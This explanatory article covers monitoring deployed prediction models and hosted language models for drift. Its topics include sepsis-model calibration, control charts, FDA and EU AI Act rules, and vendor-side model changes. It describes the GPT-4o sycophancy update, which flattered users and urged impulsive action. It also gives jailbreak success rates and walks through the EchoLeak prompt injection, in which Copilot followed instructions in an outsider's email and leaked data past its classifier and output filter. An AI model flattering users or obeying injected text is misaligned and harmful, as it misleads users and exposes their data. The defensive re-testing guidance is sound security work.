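There were 1.5 times as many cases as the model predicted. If doctors give extra care only to patients with a predicted risk above 12%, they will overlook the 200 patients in the middle group, whose actual risk is 15%.

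AUROC would not reveal this, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and the model still puts the three groups in the right order. AUROC would have been 0.79 if the predictions had been right, and it is 0.80 with the actual cases. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would conclude that the model was fine. The problem is fairly easy to fix, because the hospital can recalibrate the predicted risks without changing the ranking, whereas a loss of discrimination usually requires retraining the model.

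One summary of calibration is the average gap between predicted and actual risk, weighted by the number of patients. Here it is 3.2 percentage points. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 5 points for the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Only 2.9% of the visits there involved sepsis, so this error is large. The score is evidently not a probability, and the paper warns that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

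### Control charts

Case numbers vary by chance, so the hospital needs to decide how large a gap should trigger a review. A control chart plots a result over time and marks the limits within which it should normally stay. In the example, if the predictions are right and patients fall ill independently, the hospital should see 64 cases a month on average, with a standard deviation of

σ = √(700 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 200 × 0.10 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 7.3

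Engineers usually set the limits three standard deviations from the average, here at about 42 and 86. The 96 cases are above the upper limit, so the chart triggers a review. If the model were accurate, the count would cross one of the limits by chance about once in 370 months. A hospital with 50 such charts would therefore get a false alarm about every seven months.

This chart is slow to find small changes. If the average rose to 75 cases a month, the count would pass 86 in fewer than one month in ten, and the hospital would wait about a year for an alarm. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses. Let z be the month's excess over 64 cases divided by σ. Starting from zero, the hospital updates a running total S each month:

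new S = max(0, old S + z − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 keeps the total, S, near zero while the model is accurate. With 75 cases a month, z averages 1.5, so S grows by about 1 a month and passes a limit of 5 after about six months. A lower limit would shorten this delay but cause more false alarms.

*SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example record with simpler triggers. The hospital reviews calibration and AUROC for separate groups of patients every quarter. It must revalidate the model if AUROC falls below 0.72 or the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10%. With the figures in the table above, the AUROC trigger would not fire. Cases rose from an expected 6.4% of patients to 9.6%, so the prevalence trigger would fire if "10%" means a relative change (the increase was 50%) but not if it means percentage points (the increase was 3.2). Reviewers could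 reasonably disagree about which is meant, so a hospital should specify it.

How often a hospital should check a model depends partly on how fast models drift when there is no pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* found that an intensive care sepsis model built on patients from 2008 to 2010 had become less accurate by 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms. Dutta and colleagues compared a sepsis model's AUROC week by week for five and a half months and found no drift. If these results are typical, a yearly review would catch slow drift soon enough and hospitals would need triggers mainly for sudden changes, but two studies of one condition are weak evidence for this.

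### Late outcomes and disputed ones

Researchers often define sepsis using Sepsis-3, which requires a culture of blood or another body fluid, antibiotics, and signs of organ damage within set periods around the suspected infection. The hospital must therefore wait a few days to label a case, and longer to collect enough cases to judge the model. In 2020, the share of patients with alerts more than doubled within three weeks. A monthly chart of outcomes would have had at most one point from the pandemic by the time Michigan paused the alerts.

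Other models take much longer to test. A hospital that predicts whether patients will have a heart attack within ten years can't fully test this year's predictions until the mid-2030s. Until then, it can monitor earlier signs, such as the number of alerts or a shift in its patient population. It can measure that shift with the population stability index, which banks also use.

Even once the data are in, researchers disagree about who had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits:

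| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A hospital that defined sepsis by SEP-1 in one review and by Adult Sepsis Event in the next would record a sharp drop in performance even though the model had not changed.

The unit of analysis can matter even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system, without tuning it to local patients. Using each patient's highest score, from the eight hours before onset for those with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else, gave an AUROC of 0.86. Judging repeated predictions through the stay by whether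 sepsis followed within eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts from 14.5% to about 4%.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient figure overstates the model's performance, partly because it ignores false alarms that came long before a patient developed sepsis. The lower figure is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift, though it depends on the choice of time window. A hospital could use either figure to track drift, as long as it uses the same one every time and records which one it used.

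### When doctors act on the alert

A useful alert changes the outcome that the hospital later uses to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without the alerts, 40 of them would, but doctors treat them early and prevent deterioration in 20. In the records, only 20 of the 100 alerts then appear correct, although 40 were. Effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate, and the hospital might switch off a model that is helping patients.

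Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. They estimate how much the model has changed the overall rate of bad outcomes, and use this to work out what would have happened without it:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − (change in the outcome rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model lowered deterioration by 20 cases in 1,000, a change of −0.02, and flagged 0.1 of patients. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.40, which is correct.

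The change in the outcome rate is hard to estimate because the hospital needs to know how well the treatment works on these patients, and doctors don't choose whom to treat at random. The hospital can't test whether it has accounted for everything that influenced their choices. Ansari and colleagues have checked the method only in simulations. The method also assumes one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it can't yet correct results for a sepsis score that the software recalculates every 15 minutes. Ansari and colleagues also describe earlier simulations in which a CUSUM chart became less effective as doctors trusted the model more.

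Sepsis models can also be biased in the opposite direction. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are both part of the Sepsis-3 definition. A doubtful case can then count as sepsis because of the alert, which makes the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this in their four-system study, but found that the rate of sepsis had not changed noticeably after the new version arrived. That is reassuring, although all four systems had used the old alerts for years, so their earlier rates may have contained the same bias.

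The cleanest solution is to withhold alerts from some patients at random and compare them with the rest, but this may put patients at risk once staff rely on the alerts. A hospital can avoid this risk by running the model silently before launch, calculating scores without showing them to anyone. Dutta's and Tuttle's teams both did this. Silent testing gives a baseline unaffected by the alerts, but it doesn't help with drift that begins after they go live.

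### Updates the FDA approves in advance

A model that has drifted can be updated, but the new version needs testing too. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and a significant change ordinarily requires a new submission to the agency. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker obtain approval for specified future changes along with the device. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that the maker can then make those changes without separate authorisations. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

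A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The maker proposes the tests and pass marks, and the FDA reviews them. For a sepsis alert, an invented plan might look like this:

| Item | What the maker commits to |
|---|---|
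| Planned change | Retrain the model once a year on new patients from hospitals already using it |
| Test data | 20,000 stays at five or more hospitals, none of them used in training |
| Accuracy | AUROC of at least 0.85, and no age group with lower sensitivity than under the current version |
| Calibration | Between 0.8 and 1.25 times as many actual cases as predicted |
| If a test fails | Record the failure and keep the current version |
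| Release | Tell hospitals what changed, and keep the old version ready |
| Impact | The new version may raise more alerts in small hospitals, so report their results separately |

The maker has to document each change it makes under the plan, including the test results. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules. For example, the maker would need a new submission to extend the alert from adults to children, because that changes what the device is for. It also can't lower the AUROC requirement to 0.80 on its own to pass an update that scores 0.82, because the FDA approved the tests as part of the plan.

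Fixing the pass marks before anyone has seen the results is the best feature of this system, for the same reason that triggers work better when an organisation defines them in advance. Its main limit is that it governs changes to the device, but the change in 2020 was in the patients. A plan from 2019 could have allowed retraining on new patients, but the maker would have needed enough labelled COVID-19 cases to pass the tests. Until then, the hospital could only switch the alert off or put up with it.

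On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to identify and manage drift. Comments were due by 1 December 2025 (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). One of the six topics was which monitoring results should trigger a response and what the response should be, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* is intended for discussion and sets no requirements. The agency's separate guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle was still a non-binding draft when Mirto and colleagues reviewed it in 2026.

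Few makers seem to plan for monitoring voluntarily. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, cites a study by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after release. The share of models that are monitored could be higher, because a maker without a published plan may still monitor its device, and so may the hospitals that use it. But hospitals can't be relied on to do this, since Wong and colleagues note that they commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

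### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that sell them, to monitor the systems after release. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices and the software that hospitals use to triage emergency patients. The provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and use these data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. It must set out how it will do this in a post-market monitoring plan. The Act doesn't set an interval for new tests, so the provider has to choose one that suits the risk.

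The Act treats updates much as the FDA does. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Yearly retraining on a documented schedule could therefore go ahead without a new assessment, but extending the sepsis alert to children would require one.

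A hospital's mix of patients can change without anyone modifying the system, so a repeat of April 2020 would not by itself require a new assessment under Article 43(4). The provider would have to notice the problem through its monitoring under Article 72. How well this works will depend on hospitals passing on their data, because the provider doesn't see the patients.

The Act is more specific about records. In its technical documentation, the provider must describe how it tested the system and which data and measures it used, and include test logs and dated, signed test reports. The logs and reports must also cover the changes the provider determined in advance. An inspector could then check whether the provider tested an update before releasing it and who approved the result.

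Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation already requires device makers to monitor their products after sale, as Mirto and colleagues point out.

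Some providers will struggle to produce the required evidence because they didn't build the model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a system that uses another company's language model to rank job applicants. The provider of the finished system must meet the Act's requirements but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. A hospital software company that rented a language model to summarise patient records would be in the same position.

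## Hosted language models that change without notice

A company that rents a language model lacks technical information about it. The model also runs on the supplier's computers, so its behaviour can change even if the customer changes nothing on its side.

Suppose the retailer's engineers leave their assistant alone for six months, sending the same prompts to the same *endpoint*, the internet address at which the supplier serves the model. The supplier may meanwhile install a new version under the old name, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Such edits affected Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, three times in 2025. Its maker, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). To save money, a supplier may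 also compress the weights by storing them with fewer digits, which slightly changes the model. It may also send requests to other servers or introduce a fault in the software that runs the model.

Some changes replace the model entirely. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, to another with about twice as many weights. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected the switch from outside the company, then found it in Together's public changelog (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). A customer that didn't read the changelog could have kept citing test results for a model it no longer used.

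### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early evidence comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4 changed a great deal in three months:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
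| Count the "happy numbers" in a range, an arithmetic puzzle | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Write a short program | Runs as delivered and passes its tests | 52% | 10% |
| Opinion survey | Gives an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions | Answers directly | 21% | 5% |

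GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. For instance, its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Random variation explains little of the change between versions. When Chen and colleagues ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

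Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. A model learns its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which the developer doesn't repeat. Cheaper fine-tuning afterwards changes how it responds to a given prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also found a fault in the prime-number test, which used only primes in the first version of the paper. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so each version looked accurate only on the kind of number it usually guessed.

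Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the large drop remained. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding, because they had removed numbers with a factor below 30, and about 95% of composite numbers in the range have one. The March version may have spotted the easy factors and guessed "prime" for everything else. The June version called nearly every number composite. That scores about 50% on a balanced test and is little evidence of what the model could do with a different prompt.

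The programming result is clearer. The model became better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. The June version usually put formatting marks around its code, so the code no longer ran as delivered. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of working programs was 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version.

A change like this can disrupt the retailer as much as a loss of capability, although it is much easier to fix. Suppose the retailer's software pays a refund when the assistant replies "[yes]". Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar instruction, which it followed 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, mostly because it had begun to capitalise the word. If the retailer's assistant changed in the same way, refunds would stop even though it was making the same decisions as before.

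The 2023 study shows how much two versions can differ, but not that a model changed under a fixed name, because OpenAI sold the March and June versions as separate products. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues later tested ChatGPT-5 twice in two months under the same name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. However, OpenAI could point that name at newer versions, so customers using it had no promise of stability.

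### A flattering update that passed its tests

Suppliers test their own updates, but these tests can miss serious problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

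The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early view was that, together, the changes had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An engineer who tested each change separately would have missed this combined effect.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and those who had it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user results. The user trial was probably a weak check. Thumbs-up ratings had helped train the model and were also among the measures OpenAI used in such trials, so a model that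 had learned to win approval would do well in them.

User feedback and early usage data revealed the problem within two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try some updates on volunteers first.

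Scheduled tests can miss a change that is made and reversed between them. A customer who tested ChatGPT every Wednesday would have tested the old version on both 23 and 30 April and recorded no change. Between those dates, users received a new model and then a second system prompt. More frequent tests would have helped only if they included questions likely to elicit flattery.

### Three faults in the servers

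Behaviour can also drift when the supplier has no intention of changing the model. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the developer of the Claude models explains how three faults in its serving systems made replies worse in August and September 2025:

| Fault | What users received | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Poorer replies | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; Anthropic began to release the fix on 4 September |
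| A wrong setting corrupted the choice of words | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September |
| New code exposed a hidden fault in other software | Sometimes the most likely next word was missing from consideration | Haiku 3.5, from late August to 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 |

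The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests between servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Some customers were affected far more than others, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too.

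The third fault began in August, when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a related problem. They believed they had fixed the cause and did not realise that the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. This is a good reason to keep a regression test even after the problem it was written for seems to have gone.

Anthropic did not catch these faults through its benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, or by releasing changes to a small group first. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and may still give the right final answer. With the third fault, the same prompt could also work on one request and fail on the next. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

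Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones until they persisted. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's change. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic told customers in a status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. These continuous tests seem the most useful of the changes, because a test on a separate machine can't find a routing fault.

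Both companies deserve credit for publishing so much detail. But they chose what to publish, and two accounts aren't enough to tell how often such problems occur or how many go unreported.

### Rerunning a fixed set of prompts

The retailer can check for itself by sending a fixed set of prompts every week and scoring the replies. It needs enough prompts to tell a real fall from chance. For two runs of n prompts each, with a share p₁ correct in the first and p₂ in the second, the usual test divides the fall by its standard error:

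z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the average of the two shares. If the model has not changed, z lies outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

Suppose the assistant's score falls from 90% to 86%. The first Anthropic fault could have done this in its worst hour, if the 16% of misdirected requests were right only 65% of the time. With 400 prompts,

z = 0.04 / √(2 × 0.88 × 0.12/400) ≈ 1.7

which is below the threshold, so the retailer would probably dismiss it. With 1,000 prompts z is about 2.8, and the same fall counts as significant. Because scores vary by chance, a real fall of this size would trigger the test about 41% of the time with 400 prompts and 78% with 1,000. Neither test would notice the original fault, which affected 0.8% of requests and so could lower the score by at most 0.8 points.

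A weekly test at the 5% level also raises an average of 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year. If the retailer compares every run with a single January run, these alarms will tend to cluster, because a January score that is high by chance makes every later week look worse. The retailer could require stronger evidence, such as a z of 3.3, which would cut false alarms to about one every twenty years. But 1,000 prompts would then detect the four-point fall only about 29% of the time.

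#### Comparing each prompt with itself

The formula above treats the two runs as if they used different prompts. Since the prompts are the same, the retailer can do better by counting only those whose result changed. If b prompts went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Prompts that were right both times or wrong both times don't affect z. In the medical exam above, GPT-4's score fell by 4.2 points while 12.2% of its answers changed. If the retailer sees a similar pattern in its 400 prompts, 32 might become wrong and 16 become right. The score still falls from 90% to 86%, but z is now 16/√48 ≈ 2.3, which is significant. If only 24 results had changed, with 20 becoming wrong and 4 becoming right, z would be 3.3.

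Pairing helps most when the model answers consistently. If its answers often change by chance, b and c both grow and hide the real change. The retailer can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and comparing the averages. It should also send each prompt as a separate conversation, since a single conversation may stay on one server and miss a routing fault.

#### Adding up the weeks

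A sequential test combines the results of successive runs instead of judging each week alone. The cumulative sum chart, which hospitals can use to count unexpected sepsis cases, also works here. Suppose the retailer has run its 400 prompts often enough to know that the normal score is 90%. A single week's score then has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a four-point fall is about 2.7 standard errors. The chart subtracts the usual allowance of 0.5 and adds the remaining 2.2 to a running total each week, so the total passes a limit of 5 in about three weeks. If nothing has changed, the chart raises a false alarm about once in 18 years.

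Part of this gain comes from the more accurate baseline, which would also improve a simple weekly test. The main drawback is the delay, since three weeks is a long time if the assistant is paying refunds to the wrong people. A sensible policy is therefore to act at once on a very bad week and use the running total for smaller falls. It takes few prompts to detect a large failure. If the assistant has started to write "[Yes]" instead of "[yes]", the first ten replies will show it.

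### Detecting a change without correct answers

Scoring replies takes work, and many of a shop's questions have no single correct answer. Another approach is to ask only whether the replies have changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. They send the same prompts to both systems, or to one system on two dates, and count the positions at which two replies contain the same token, a word or piece of a word. Then they calculate

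distance = similarity within sample 1 + similarity within sample 2 − 2 × similarity between samples

For example, if replies from the same month agree at 12 of 50 positions on average and replies from different months agree at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model had not changed, the expected distance would be zero. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two samples many times and count how often the distance is at least 6.

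With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4% across the cases tried, with a 5% false alarm rate. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's freely available Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

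*You've Changed* (2025) applies another standard two-sample comparison, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to text collected at different times. It also suggests that developers share the cost of collecting the text.

Since then the methods have become far cheaper. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a probability, and some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send only the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and watch these numbers for changes. Even one small step of extra training usually moves them by more than their normal variation. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned the numbers.

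The 2026 method of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's replies. They look for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Even with randomness switched off, tiny rounding differences decide which token appears, so the reply varies. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. An unchanged model with an even tie has a one in four chance of giving the same token three times in a row, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so for all of five such prompts.

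Both papers tested their methods on small models with known changes, many of them tiny. AUROC here measures how well each method separates changed models from unchanged ones:

| Method | What it needs | AUROC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fixed algebra questions | Correct answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison | Replies | 0.67 | $146 |
| Tracking log probabilities | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
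| Tied prompts | Replies, with randomness switched off | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from a different set of models, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. The difference in accuracy between the algebra questions and log probabilities could be due to chance, because the 95% intervals overlap, but the difference in cost could not. Gao and colleagues' test does badly here mainly because the changes are smaller than the ones it was designed to find.

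In real use, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. No supplier confirmed any of them. Two of those asked did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be especially stable. The researchers found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found a higher rate, with lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days, but they had chosen endpoints for their low price.

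These tests detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of a difference and the difference in programming scores. The tests therefore work well as triggers for a fuller check. The retailer could run a cheap detector every hour and, when it fires, send its own 1,000 prompts to find out whether customers would notice the change. At 0.86 changes a year, it would need the larger test about once a year instead of every week. It should still schedule some runs of the larger test, because a detector that reads one token may miss a fault that affects few requests or appears only in long replies.

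### What to ask of a supplier

The retailer can detect a change only after it has happened, but a contract can give it time to prepare. The most useful term is a *fixed version*, also called a pinned version, which the supplier promises not to alter. The promise should cover the weights, their compression and the system prompt, and it should rule out redirecting requests to another model. A serving fault can still change the replies, so a fixed version reduces the need for monitoring but does not remove it.

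Staying on an old version can also mean missing safety improvements. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a popular trick for bypassing GPT-4's refusals worked on 78% of sensitive questions in March 2023 and on 31% in June. A customer who stayed on the March version to keep its output format would also have kept its weaker defence against this trick.

The contract should require notice of every change, including those the supplier considers minor. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT. A customer may have to bargain for such terms, because Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026) advises technology companies to describe behaviour drift in their contracts as a natural characteristic of AI systems and not a breach of warranty. It also advises them to cap their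 liability and make customers responsible for having people check high-risk results.

Providers eventually retire fixed versions. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept them for only a few months before requiring developers to move. The contract should therefore give a retirement date and a period in which the old and new versions are both available. If the retailer needs three weeks to test the new version, two to rewrite its prompts and one to test again, then with 30 days' notice it would have to switch before it had finished.

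A forced migration puts nearly every earlier conclusion in doubt, so the retailer should re-test everything, including refusals, refunds and resistance to attack. It should first run its existing prompts on both versions and compare each pair of results. It should then adjust the prompts and the software that reads the replies, and test the new version again. Both rounds matter because, in the 2023 programming results, the new version looked far worse than the old one before any adjustment but was better afterwards.

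Once the supplier switches off the old version, nobody can test it again. Before then, the retailer should save that version's replies to the whole prompt set, with the date and the exact version name. If customers later complain that the assistant has changed, those replies may be the only evidence of how it used to behave.

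## Prompt injection: re-testing an assistant after a disclosed attack

A test for changes in an assistant's replies can't detect an attack that already worked before anything changed. An organisation has to find such an attack itself or hear about it from someone else, which can take months.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Copilot retrieves relevant emails, files and chats to answer an employee's question. If it retrieved an outsider's email containing instructions, it could follow them and send the outsider confidential information without the employee clicking on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. The attack is a prompt injection because Copilot treated text in the retrieved email as instructions.

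### Five months from report to publication

The main dates come from Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), and Goldman's interview with Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). The April and June entries also draw on GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

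| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim finds the flaw and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft reserves a catalogue number for the flaw and attempts a first fix |
| May | Microsoft discovers further problems and changes its servers again |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes the catalogue entry, and Aim publishes its research |

Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May, whereas Gruss said that Microsoft took five months, which would put it in June. He called this very slow for such a flaw and said the delay was partly because the flaw was new, so Aim had to explain it to several Microsoft teams. Aim held back its research until Microsoft had finished, so customers heard of the flaw only after the fix.

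The catalogue entry describes the flaw in one sentence. Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), is far more detailed and explains how the attack passed several separate safeguards, including a classifier meant to detect hidden instructions and a filter on Copilot's answers. Both attackers and defenders of other assistants could learn from it.

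### What a customer could verify

Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers and that customers did not need to do anything. Customers had to take most of this on trust. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and the catalogue entry gives no version number, so customers couldn't check whether they had the repaired version. They also couldn't test the old version or examine the evidence that nobody had used the attack.

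GCVE shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation either. This is reassuring, but an attack designed to leave the employee unaware would produce few complaints. According to Ravia, Aim knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent the attack. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to stress this.

After publication, a customer could search its stored email for messages like the one Aim described, although an attacker might have worded theirs differently. It could also send a harmless test message to an account containing only invented data and see whether Copilot followed its instructions. If it didn't, the customer would know that this message failed on that day, but not when Microsoft had fixed the flaw or whether a similar message would work.

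The catalogue entry also shows a problem with using severity scores as triggers. The flaw's score was 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database. Only Microsoft judged that an attack could reach beyond the flawed component and alter some data. An organisation that re-tests only after flaws scored 9 or higher would re-test if it used Microsoft's score, but not if it used the database's. A better trigger is a published attack on any assistant with similar access, whatever the flaw's score.

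### Following the disclosure at the retailer

The retailer doesn't use Copilot, but its own assistant also reads text from strangers, in emails and product reviews. The engineer who sees Aim's report must first decide whether the assistant is exposed. It can look up customers' addresses, pay refunds and send replies outside the company, so an attacker could use it to extract addresses or obtain refunds. If it only answered questions from public help pages, the same attack would achieve little.

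The retailer should restrict the assistant immediately, because reproducing the attack may take days. It could require staff to approve each refund, or let the assistant see only the orders of the customer it is answering. Reddy and Gujral recommend this approach, called least privilege, in which a system has only the access its task requires. Approving 1,000 refunds a day by hand would be expensive, so the retailer might require approval only above $50 and pay smaller refunds only to the card used for the purchase. Attackers would then have much less reason to request small refunds, because they couldn't redirect the money.

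Engineers should then reproduce the failure on a copy of the assistant. The copy uses invented customers, has no connection to the internet and has a refund tool that writes to a log instead of paying. The attack has worked if the log shows a refund that nobody in the test requested.

The team needs to repeat each attempt because the assistant's replies vary. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes that a test report record what the attacker could do, what behaviour resulted, how often and under what conditions, what harm followed and how to reduce it. An entry such as "A stranger with no account obtained a refund in 7 of 20 attempts, using one email each time" is more useful than "The attack worked" because the team can compare it with later results.

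If none of the 20 attempts works, the retailer still can't conclude that its assistant is safe. The published attack targeted Copilot and may need small changes to work elsewhere. In *Securing AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned that attacks on machine-learning systems tend to be brittle and often fail, and that the same base model can be vulnerable for one user but not another because each adapts it. The retailer therefore has to adapt the attack to its own assistant before it can learn much from a failed attempt.

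### Why a fix is often partial

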